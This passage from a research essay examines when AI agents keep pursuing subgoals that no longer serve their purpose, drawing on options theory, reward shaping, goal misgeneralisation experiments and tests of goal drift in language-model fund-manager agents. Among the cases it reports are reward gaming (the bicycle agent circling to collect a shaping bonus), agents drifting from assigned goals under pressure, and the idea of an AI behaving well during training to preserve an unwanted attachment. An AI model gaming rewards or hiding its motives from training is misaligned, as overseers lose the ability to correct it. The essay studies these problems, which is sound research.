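The agent then earns 4 points instead of the 7 it would have earned with enough mortar. An agent that couldn't change its goal would earn nothing. The developers ran 260 trials with different amounts of mortar and numbers of goals. Agents that could change goals scored the same as agents with fixed goals when mortar was plentiful, but higher when it was scarce. Agents with fixed goals scored zero in the worst shortages.

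The developers could instead have written the substitutions into the planner. That would have avoided the failed first attempt, but they would have had to anticipate each substitution in the planning rules. The higher-level process works with any planner but requires extra computation.

The agent with fixed goals earned nothing for an unfinished cemented tower, so it was easy to beat. The test also concerned goals that had become impossible, whereas Ruth can still buy boxes but has no use for them. MIDCA includes a step that checks whether its current goals are still relevant, but these trials varied only the mortar and the number of goals, and towers were always worth building.

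Replacing a goal with a similar one can preserve a stale subgoal. MIDCA's substitution worked because uncemented towers still earned points. But if the hardware shop ran out of boxes, Ruth might use the same method to switch to plastic crates, even though she was no longer moving. To avoid this, an agent has to check what the replacement goal is for, as well as whether it is achievable.

### Routines with their own stopping rules

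Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have a more precise way of describing a subgoal and when to abandon it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) describe routines that they call options. An option has three parts:

- the situations in which the agent can start it;
- a policy, which tells the agent what to do at each step;
- a stopping rule, which gives the chance that the option ends at each point.

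In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues give the example of an option for docking a robot with its battery charger. The robot can start the option only when it can see the charger. The option's policy steers the robot to the charger, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

The robot may learn such a routine, or its programmers may write it by hand. Either way, the stopping rule depends on the routine's own subgoal. If someone calls the robot to a more urgent job when it is halfway to the charger, the rule will not make it turn round, and a robot that always finishes its routines will dock before starting the new job.

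Sutton and colleagues add a check at every step that compares two expected returns. A return is the total reward from that step on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

- Q(h, o) is the expected return if the agent, after the events h, continues option o until its normal end and then follows its usual policy for choosing options.
- V(s) is the expected return if it ends the option now, in situation s, and uses that same policy to choose afresh.

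The agent may abandon the option whenever Q(h, o) < V(s). Sutton and colleagues prove that allowing this never lowers the agent's expected return from any starting point, and raises it if the agent has any chance of reaching a point where it will abandon an option.

The proof first changes a single option and leaves all the agent's later choices as they were. If the agent finds no reason to abandon the option during a run, nothing changes. If it abandons the option, it receives V(s), the value of choosing again, instead of Q(h, o), the smaller value of continuing. Suppose continuing is worth 6, choosing again is worth 8, and the agent reaches this point on 30 per cent of its runs. Ignoring discounting, the change adds 0.3 × (8 − 6) = 0.6 to its expected return.

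The same argument applies to each later option the agent chooses, and each replacement leaves the expected return the same or raises it. Repeating this indefinitely gives an agent that can abandon any of its options and whose expected return is at least as high as the original agent's.

### Cutting the corner at a landmark

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the theorem with an agent crossing an open space. It had seven routines, each of which took it straight to a particular landmark and worked only within a certain distance of that landmark. One landmark was at the goal. The agent lost a point for every step, so the best route was the shortest.

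| How the agent travels | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Follows each routine all the way to its landmark | 600 |
| Abandons a routine when another is worth more | 474 |
| Takes the best route possible without the routines | 425 |

Reaching a landmark mattered only because it brought the agent within range of the next one. Once the next landmark was in range, the rest of the walk to the first was unnecessary. The agent that could abandon its routines skipped it and headed for the next landmark, which removed 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps.

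Checking took little extra computation because the agent had already worked out the value of each option when it planned its route. Each check only compared values it had or could easily calculate. This explains why constant checking helped here and not in Tileworld, where the world kept changing while the agent deliberated. The theorem does not account for the time or computation that checking uses.

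A second example involved moving an object from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One routine moved it to position 1 and stopped it there, and another could take over anywhere beyond 0.5 and bring it to rest at 2. An agent that completed the first routine before switching braked almost to a standstill halfway and took more than 200 steps, while one that could abandon the routine early took 121.

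Sutton and colleagues also tested a simulated aircraft that had to photograph several sites and return before it ran out of fuel. It earned nothing at a site if the sky there was cloudy, and the weather at each site kept changing at random. They compared three ways of choosing where to fly, using 100 simulated missions:

- An agent that had calculated the value of flying to each site, allowing for changes in the weather, and could abandon a flight partway did best.
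- An agent with the same calculations that completed each flight before choosing the next came second.
- A planner that searched for the best tour on the assumption that the weather would stay as it was, and planned again whenever it changed, did worst.

The planner that reconsidered its entire tour after every change in the weather came last, behind even an agent that never turned back from a site. Each time it replanned, it again wrongly assumed that the current weather would never change. In this task, predicting well mattered more than reconsidering often.

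### What the theorem assumes about the estimates

The proof assumes that Q and V are the true values of the agent's original policy and that the world's rules don't change. The agent doesn't need to know these values everywhere, because it can complete an option wherever it lacks them. But a wrong estimate can make the check harmful. If continuing an option is worth 8 and choosing again is worth 6, an agent that estimates the second value at 9 will abandon the option and lose 2.

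Small errors in the estimates need not ruin the method. In preliminary trials of the aircraft task, Sutton and colleagues used crudely learned estimates and got results very close to those from the exact ones. This is encouraging, but it comes from one task and provides little evidence about the effect of errors that are all in the same direction.

Outdated values are a more serious problem here. A rat that compared its stored values before every press would keep working for spoiled food, because neither value would have changed. Comparing values counts as re-derivation only if the agent recalculates them when the food, or its beliefs about the food, changes.

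An agent with an explicit goal and sound estimates can drop a subgoal partway through and do better as a result. The landmark agent placed no value on reaching landmarks for their own sake. It is the clearest working example of what Yudkowsky wanted from a causal goal system, though only in a world simple enough for the agent to calculate the values in advance.

### Rewarding a step towards the goal

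An agent's real goal may be so far away that the agent rarely receives any reward while learning. Programmers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. This gives a subgoal some value of its own, at least during training.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

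The agent was still pursuing its purpose, because riding towards the goal was part of what its programmers had rewarded, and circling was a good way to get that reward. Re-deriving its subgoals from the reward would have led it to keep circling. The programmers had turned their own means into one of the agent's ends, which is the error Yudkowsky warned against.

Klassen's teaching slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simpler version. The bicycle moves along four positions in a line, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point and the move into the goal earns 100, so riding straight from the first position to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97.

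If each forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move earns 2 in total and a backward move still loses 1, so moving one position forward and back gains 1. With no discounting, the agent can earn more reward by repeating this loop forever than by reaching the goal.

The remedy, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved correct, is to give each position a number called its potential. The bonus for a move then depends on how the potential changes:

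F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

- s is the position before the move, and s′ the position after it.
- Φ is the potential of a position, which the programmer chooses.
- γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full.

Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With γ at 1, riding from the first position to the second earns a bonus of 3 − 0 = 3, and riding back earns 0 − 3 = −3. The bonuses cancel, so the loop loses 2 points, as it did without them.

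The next table applies the three sets of rewards to a rider who loops between the first two positions before riding to the goal. Klassen gives the goal the same potential as the last position, so the final move earns no bonus.

| Loops before riding to the goal | No bonus | Bonus for forward moves only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 86 |
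| 100 | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 to every row, so riding straight to the goal is still best. The forward-only bonus makes every extra loop look worthwhile.

The cancellation also works when later rewards count for less. If the agent goes from a to b and then to c, its two bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(b) − Φ(a)] + γ[γΦ(c) − Φ(b)] = γ²Φ(c) − Φ(a)

The potential of b cancels out of the total. After T moves, every intermediate potential has cancelled in the same way, leaving γ to the power T times the final potential, minus the starting potential. When γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bonuses over an unending run therefore add up to −Φ(a) whatever the agent does, so they can't make one plan better than another.

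Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may lead to a worse policy. Programmers can still reward subgoals within this rule. In one of the paper's test worlds, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

A potential-based bonus leaves no lasting attachment to the subgoal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner receiving such bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The bonus therefore acts like a high initial estimate of the subgoal's value, which experience can correct. The forward-only bonus never wears off, because the agent receives it again each time it moves forward.

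This neatly separates a stored value from an end, but programmers often do without the guarantee, perhaps because they find it hard to express their advice as a potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler bonuses without that guarantee. Those robots work, so such bonuses don't always lead to circling, but designers still need to test whether a robot is performing the task or just collecting the bonus.

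### The nearest door

An agent can do a subtask perfectly and still harm the larger task, even without a badly chosen bonus. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) describes a method in which a programmer divides a task into smaller tasks, each with its own subgoal. The agent learns a value for each part, and these add up to a value for the whole.

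Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a room to reach an office. The left door is 4 steps from the robot and 20 from the office, while the right door is 5 steps from both. If the robot learns "leave the room" as a separate task and tries to finish it quickly, it will choose the left door and take 24 steps to reach the office instead of 10.

More practice at leaving rooms won't correct this, because the robot already leaves as fast as it can. The subtask leaves out the fact that makes the right door better. The robot is like the employee whose institution pays him for each car door he opens, except that here the mistake is in how a programmer divided up the work.

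MAXQ offers a partial remedy because it also learns values for the whole task. Dietterich shows that an agent can use these values to choose individual actions without following the hierarchy rigidly, and reports experiments in which this improved performance. The procedure resembles policy improvement, a standard method in which an agent considers each possible action, assuming it will return to its old policy afterward.

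In the example, one step to the right would put the robot four steps from the right door and five from the left. Its old routine would then take it out through the right door. The total would be 1 + 4 + 5, or 10 steps, so a robot using this kind of check would turn right.

The same check fails if the robot starts one step further left, three steps from the left door and six from the right. After one step to the right, it would still be nearer the left door, so its old routine would send it back. The check therefore counts 25 steps for stepping right and 23 for continuing left, and the robot goes left, although the best route takes only 11. To find that route, it would have to look two steps ahead or repeat the improvement using its new policy.

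The robot's programmer could also fix the problem by including the remaining distance to the office when scoring each door. The programmer can do this because "leave the room" is an explicit subtask, with a stopping rule and a value that someone can inspect. If a network had learned to head for the nearest door without an explicit subtask, its programmer would have no obvious place to make the correction.

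## Trained neural networks that keep pursuing a former means

Nobody writes subgoals into most neural networks. A training algorithm rewards some of the network's behaviour and adjusts its internal connections to make that behaviour more likely. Because the algorithm responds only to behaviour, a network that seeks a means for its own sake can score as well in training as one that works out what the means is for.

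Mallen and Shlegeris generalised this point in *The behavioral selection model* (December 2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They expect AIs to end up with motivations that lead to the behaviour that training selects. Several very different motivations can do this. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that AIs that behave identically in training may act in radically different ways once deployed, depending on what motivated them.

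Training may favour the means over the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to recognise than the real one, or when the agent encounters it more often and so gets more feedback on it. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

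### Rewarding a learner for opening boxes

Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated an evolutionary process of this kind in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They measured an agent's fitness by how much food it ate in its life, but the agent learned from a separate reward function that it had from birth. They searched for the reward function that led to the most eating.

The agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. Only eating added to its fitness, so opening a box was purely a means to eating.

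In one version, agents lived for 10,000 steps and could find food throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions in each version. The table shows the rewards that the best functions assigned to a hungry agent.

| State of the boxes | Food throughout life | No food in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| One half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
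| One half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| One open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, so both reward functions in effect rewarded opening boxes. Eating earned a larger reward, between 0.3 and 0.7. In both versions, agents with these reward functions ate more over their lives than agents with the best reward function based on eating alone. When the food arrived late, the agents rewarded for opening boxes had already learned to reach and open them.

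Agents in the late-food version had never eaten before the food appeared, so they could not have built up a stored value for boxes from eating. Singh and colleagues point out that a potential-based bonus, which experience gradually cancels, would have helped only if it had lasted until the food came. A permanent reward for opening boxes did not fade, so it would also have kept the agents opening boxes if the food had later disappeared for good.

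The reward for the means had to be the right size. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that measured this balance more closely. Agents gained fitness only from eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

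Each agent valued opening boxes as an end from birth, although the process that selected its reward function favoured this as a means. Unlike Allport's miser, who supposedly did so, no agent changed its ends during its life. The agents also used lookup tables instead of neural networks, and the researchers selected among reward functions, whereas developers usually fix the reward before they train a network. The simulations therefore show why selection can favour an agent that values a means directly, but they don't show that ordinary training creates one.

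### What limited planners gain

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested whether a planner still needs a reward for a means when it can work out what the means is for. In the test, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor.

In the first version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere, and a planner that looked eight steps ahead could always work out how to reach it. Planners that looked fewer steps ahead usually caught more worms if they were also rewarded for doing things they hadn't done recently, because this made them explore. Some did as well as planners that looked two steps further ahead and were rewarded only for worms. The extra reward didn't help planners that looked eight steps ahead.

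In the second version, the bird could see the worm only when it reached the same square. The planner looked far enough ahead, but its model of the world couldn't represent which corridors the bird had already checked.

| How the bird chose its moves | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| At random | 60 |
| Planned with a reward for worms only | 0.09 |
| Planned with rewards for worms and for exploring | 745 |
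| Planned while keeping track of where the worm might be | 1,153 |

The bird rewarded only for worms planned every move toward the real goal, and did far worse than a bird that moved at random. It got stuck because its model kept predicting worms in places where it had found them before. This is a more extreme version of the courier's problem with the bridge. A direct reward for exploring largely made up for the poor model, but a better model worked even better.

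Singh and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) that fits these results. An agent that fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants if it wanted only descendants. Real agents lack that understanding, so they leave more descendants if they also want food and sex. Similarly, a developer whose AI has limited foresight may get better results by rewarding a means, but the AI then keeps wanting that means when circumstances change.

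### Agents that collect too many keys

Langosco and colleagues tested neural networks on a task in which an agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it reached and used up one key each time it opened a chest. It earned a reward only for opening chests, so keys were useful only for that purpose.

The mazes contained twice as many chests as keys during training but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so at least half of the test keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

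The agents earned much less reward in the test than in training, but Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agents collected. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal. In a similar case from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents earned a point for each apple they collected and lost one if a monster caught them. Some agents collected shields at the expense of apples.

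In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the key task with 3 keys and 10 chests in the training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. In a training level, an agent whose goal is to open as many chests as possible needs every key, so it behaves much like one whose goal is to collect keys for their own sake. In a test level, seven of the ten keys are useless for opening chests, so the two agents should behave differently.

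The keys look like a former means that has become an end, but the experiment leaves several other explanations open. It did not show that the agents first wanted keys to open chests and later came to want keys for their own sake. Training may have taught them to go for keys from the start, before they learned anything about what keys were for. In that case, keys were always a substitute for the real goal, and the agents' motives did not change.

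The agents may also not have learned that they could have too many keys. In training, keys never outnumbered chests, so each key was worth collecting. The agents could observe how many chests were in the test maze, but they had never had to learn how that number affected the value of a key.

A stored value would also explain the behaviour. Each extra key in training allowed the agent to open one more chest, so a stored estimate would have made keys almost as valuable as chests. Learning was switched off during testing, so that estimate could not have fallen even when keys brought less reward than expected. The experiment therefore lacked the fourth step of Ruth's test, which allows time for updating.

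Even "stored value" may overstate what the network had learned. The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good each situation is. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent ran through a game level to reach a coin, which during training was always beside the wall at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers then made the wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it got there. The actor therefore wasn't heading for the situation the critic rated most highly, and behaved more as Thorndike would have predicted, with a strengthened tendency to move right. Langosco and colleagues did not run this test on the key collectors, but they may similarly have learned to approach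 keys without estimating their value.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. The test measures whether the agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward or if it is following fixed responses to what is in front of it. They checked the test only on scripted paths through a small grid. The test also wouldn't settle the question about keys, because an agent that had memorised which way to turn on every square could pass.

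*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, there may be no fact about whether the agents value keys. But an experimenter could still measure how many keys they collect when chests become worthless, and whether the number falls with experience. Those measurements would help predict what the agents will do in new situations.

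### Could a means become an end through further learning?

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that an AI might come to value a means for its own sake, which they call "intrinsification". They suggest that this happens in people because getting something a person wants, such as an item they hoped to buy, produces a reward signal in the brain. They think the same thing could happen in AI agents, and that developers might be unable to predict or control which new goals the agents acquire.

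One stated condition for this kind of drift is that the agent keeps adapting to its surroundings after training. The networks in the key-collecting experiment did not meet it because their connections were fixed by the time of the test. Their key collecting therefore can't be intrinsification during use, although something similar could have happened during training.

The argument also needs a reason why the new value would last. A stored value fades once the reward stops, so intrinsification would require that learning change what the agent is ultimately rewarded for, or that something else protect the new value from correction. In the box simulation, the reward for opening boxes lasted because an outside process had built it into the reward function. An AI that could influence its own training might also protect a new value from correction, as Byrnes feared.

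Adaptation doesn't always require retraining. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an AI's motivations when it is first deployed may differ from its later ones. It suggests that AIs that try to do whatever gets them selected could develop more ambitious and coordinated aims by passing information to one another. This argument is about what could happen and covers new aims of any kind, so it supports the possibility of drift more than it supports intrinsification in particular.

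### When further training corrects the agent

One could object that training should remove any pursuit that wastes effort. An agent that collects useless keys opens its chests later, or not at all, and so gets less reward than one that collects only the keys it needs. Further training on levels where keys are plentiful should favour the more selective agent.

The evidence supports this reply when training includes enough levels that reveal the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of such levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also ran versions with no such levels and with only such levels. They compared the key task with two in which a mouse had to find cheese. The cheese was usually in a particular corner in one task and on a dish in the other, and the revealing levels put it somewhere else. The table also includes the coin experiment from Langosco and colleagues, who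 did not try shares between zero and 2 per cent.

| Task | Share of revealing levels at which ordinary training largely worked |
|---|---|
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% |
| Coin at the end of the level | 2% |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares than these, the agents in the cheese and key tasks still did well on the usual levels but kept pursuing the wrong object on levels that distinguished it from the real goal. So a few counterexamples may not be enough to prevent this, even when the agent's reward correctly reflects the real goal in each one.

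Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training can leave a substitute goal in place when counterexamples are rare. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the total for any level is between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of training levels are revealing. An agent that pursues the substitute on those levels but behaves perfectly elsewhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that only gets within 0.02 of the best possible score may therefore produce this agent. If the agent then moves to a setting where 90 per cent of levels are revealing, and pursuing the substitute loses more than 0.5 on each, its average loss is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it will.

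Training also does little to correct wasted effort that hardly reduces the reward. Langosco and colleagues multiplied a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so an agent that spent 100 steps collecting useless keys before opening its last chest would still get about 90 per cent of that chest's value. It would get nothing for the chest if the episode ended first. The small penalty for delay may be one reason the key task needed so many revealing levels, but it can't be the full explanation, because the mouse that went to the wrong corner could lose the whole reward and needed about as many.

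Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to make agents less likely to keep pursuing a former means by choosing training levels according to regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret on levels with few chests, so the system should give it more of those levels. They prove that an agent close to minimising its worst-case regret would also score close to the best possible on any mixture of the levels, including ones that were rare in training.

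Their strongest version worked well on all three tasks whenever training included any revealing levels, even 1 in 100,000. But it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible score for each level, and developers of more complex systems usually can't calculate that. Without the program, the system estimated the best possible score as the highest reward the agent had ever earned on that level.

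That estimate worked badly for keys and chests, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent spends so long on keys that it has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, the system will estimate its regret as zero, though it is actually two, and will stop choosing that level for practice. A strong enough attachment to a former means can thus keep the system from measuring how much reward the agent loses because of it.

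Further training might also fail if the AI could anticipate it. The behavioural selection model offers little insight into this because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges, it leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. An AI that understood it was in training might collect only the keys it needed during training, in order to keep its attachment to them. The key collectors were small networks trained for about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that they could do this.

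### A devaluation test for a network

Both experiments with keys changed the number of keys and chests, but a chest was still worth opening, so neither was a devaluation test. They are closer to Ruth's cancelled move than to the rat's spoiled food, because the surplus keys no longer led to anything the agent could use. But the change also put the agents in a situation they had never encountered, so ignorance could explain the result.

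*From personas to intentions* criticises much of the research on AI motives for a similar reason. It says that most existing methods for studying an AI's persona describe its behaviour, often in familiar situations, and don't look for evidence that would distinguish between competing motives. A closer equivalent of the rat experiment would go as follows:

1. Train two agents on levels with few keys and many chests.
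2. Remove the keys from the maze and give each agent a supply to start with. One agent now loses a point for every chest it opens, until it avoids chests. The other gets the same amount of practice, but chests still earn it a point.
3. Put both agents back in the original levels with learning switched off, and count the keys they collect.
4. Switch learning back on for the first agent, with a small penalty for every step it takes, and see whether it stops collecting keys or levels off above zero.

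If the first agent collects far fewer keys than the second at step 3, its interest in keys depended on the current value of chests. If both collect about the same number, the first agent may have a stored tendency to collect keys or may value the keys themselves, and step 4 is needed to distinguish these explanations. Without the penalty, the agent would lose nothing by continuing to collect keys, so training would not push it to stop.

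Training a network to avoid chests might also make it worse at collecting keys, or less inclined to move at all, because its connections serve many purposes at once. This problem matters less in rats. To check for it, the experimenter could include a second kind of token in the original training, such as tickets that open gates, and leave the value of the gates unchanged when training the agent to avoid chests. If the agent then ignored keys but still collected tickets as readily as before, a general loss of ability could not explain the difference.

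## Language-model agents in controlled tests and in reported incidents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a database or running code. Developers usually give it a goal in words, so an experimenter can tell it that a subgoal no longer serves its purpose. This was not possible with the networks that collected surplus keys. The experimenter can also ask the agent what it is trying to do, though its answer may not describe what causes its behaviour.

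### Three places where a subgoal can persist

Before each action, the model reads its context, which contains the developer's instructions and a transcript of the run so far. If the transcript shows the agent pursuing a subgoal fifty times, the model may pursue it again simply because language models tend to continue patterns.

Long-running agents also write plans and notes to files and read them later, sometimes in a new session. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how details disappear when an agent repeatedly summarises its notes. If Ruth were such an agent, her note "Buy ten boxes every Saturday for the move" might shrink to "Buy ten boxes every Saturday". If she then heard that the move was off, nothing in the note would show that the boxes were for the move.

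A subgoal can also persist in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and which normally stay the same between sessions. Training may have inclined the model to pursue the subgoal regardless of what its context and files contain.

| Where the subgoal persists | What restating the supergoal can do | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Correct it, if the agent works out what the supergoal now requires | Restarting without the old transcript |
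| Plan or memory file | Correct it only if the agent checks the entry against the supergoal | Editing or deleting the entry |
| Weights | Outweigh the tendency for a while, but not remove it | Further training |

A developer can look for what sustains a subgoal by removing one possible source at a time. If the agent drops the subgoal when it restarts with its notes but without the transcript, the transcript was sustaining it. If it drops the subgoal only when the notes are removed too, the notes were sustaining it. If a fresh copy with neither still pursues the subgoal, the weights are the likely source, unless the situation gives the agent a good reason to pursue it.

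### A fund manager that has to change course

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget, news and growth forecasts for several stocks. It could trade stocks and look up each company's carbon emissions. The fast-growing stocks had high emissions, so the agent couldn't pursue both profit and low emissions.

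In one experiment, researchers gave an agent one of these two goals in its instructions, then pressured it towards the other for 30 quarters without directly telling it to change its goal. An agent minimising emissions read about funds that had earned more after dropping their environmental rules, and received emails from pension funds that needed higher returns. Colleagues distracted it with unrelated questions. If it started buying stocks that conflicted with its assigned goal, it read articles praising the new strategy.

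The researchers measured the proportion of its budget that an agent spent on stocks suited to its goal, with and without pressure. The drift score was the drop between the two, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent scored 0.2. They ran each version with 20 different sets of random events.

All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents minimising emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents maximising profit. In the profit version, the more capable models drifted more: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions added that the stated goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other.

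The competing goal had never been a means to these agents' own goal, so they had not turned a means into an end. A second set of runs came closer to that case. The agent's main goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund held $5 billion. Its instructions explained that a fund of that size could make large environmental investments. Once the fund reached the target, the agent had to buy low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones it already held.

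The researchers fixed in advance the date when the fund would reach $5 billion but did not tell the agent when it arrived, so the agent had to keep checking with a tool. The longest profit phases lasted 64 quarters and used more than 90,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The researchers then scored the next 10 quarters on the agent's purchases and on how much of the fund was still in high-emission stocks at the end, compared with a fund whose agent had minimised emissions throughout.

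| Model | Behaviour after it should have returned to low emissions |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Had a purchase score of 0 in all 240 runs, and failed to sell a few old stocks in the hardest versions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Bought mostly the right stocks when under no pressure, but kept more old ones after longer profit phases |
| GPT-4o | Drifted substantially, and sometimes named the wrong goal when asked at the end of runs with added pressure |
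| GPT-4o mini | Drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, and named the wrong goal in most runs with added pressure |

The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. This is like Ruth no longer buying boxes but leaving the old ones in the hall. Leaving them there shows that she hasn't finished adjusting to the news, but it is weak evidence that she values boxes.

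Scores rose with the length of the profit phase, but a longer phase didn't necessarily produce a stronger attachment to profit. Suppose the fund gets the same budget every quarter, prices stay constant, and an agent buys only the right stocks after the switch but never sells the old ones. After a 16-quarter profit phase and 10 more quarters, 16/26 of the fund, or 62 per cent, is in the wrong stocks. After a 64-quarter phase and the same 10 quarters, the figure is 64/74, or 86 per cent. The agent behaves the same way after both switches, but its score for failing to sell is much higher after the longer phase.

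### Copying the transcript

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because their instructions were too far back in the context. They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance alone is a poor explanation for the drift.

Next, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages from the profit phase but replaced everything the agent had done with random text. The agents drifted more when the context contained more of this text. They could not have become attached to profit, because the transcript didn't show them pursuing it. However, an agent that went on producing random text would buy nothing and so get the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that the models copied their apparent past behaviour, but not that copying was why they had kept the profitable stocks. Arike and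 colleagues call the result suggestive, since most of the correlations with drift in the original runs were not statistically significant.

Another test swapped transcripts between the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the worst, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's transcripts, possibly because they contained more reasoning about the final goal. Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued from GPT-4o mini's transcripts, which it had never done in its own runs. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

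An agent that never checked the size of the fund would keep pursuing profit out of ignorance, like Ruth before she reads her daughter's message. Copying from the transcript resembles acting on a stored value, except that the transcript's contents don't fade when profit stops being useful. Some agents may also have bought profitable stocks to help pensioners, since emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value.

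None of the results requires the fourth explanation, that the agents had come to value profit for its own sake. The weights did not change during a run, so any such attachment would have disappeared with the transcript. The agents also pursued profit first because their instructions told them to, not because they predicted that it would help reduce emissions. The experiment therefore tested whether they could follow a two-part instruction as much as whether they could re-derive a subgoal.

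### Newer models and inherited transcripts

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of them drifted noticeably over 30 quarters of pressure. But when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

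In the runs with a change of goal, the agent had to minimise emissions first and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most then had low drift scores, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-quarter first phase and 10 further quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within its 10 quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental stocks.

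Ignorance of the goal can't explain this, though some agents may have been unsure what the goal required. In a separate test, Menon and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, only one of which stated that the agent's budget included the stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini drifted with the vaguer instructions but consistently reached the goal with the explicit ones. The change made little difference for most other models, so ambiguity is at most part of the explanation.

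Another experiment removed the original end, as the first step of Ruth's test requires. After the models had maximised profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the instructions at the top of the context to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting. The standard version of Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept maximising profit. They may have overlooked the change or treated 15 quarters of consistent behaviour as a better guide to what they should do.

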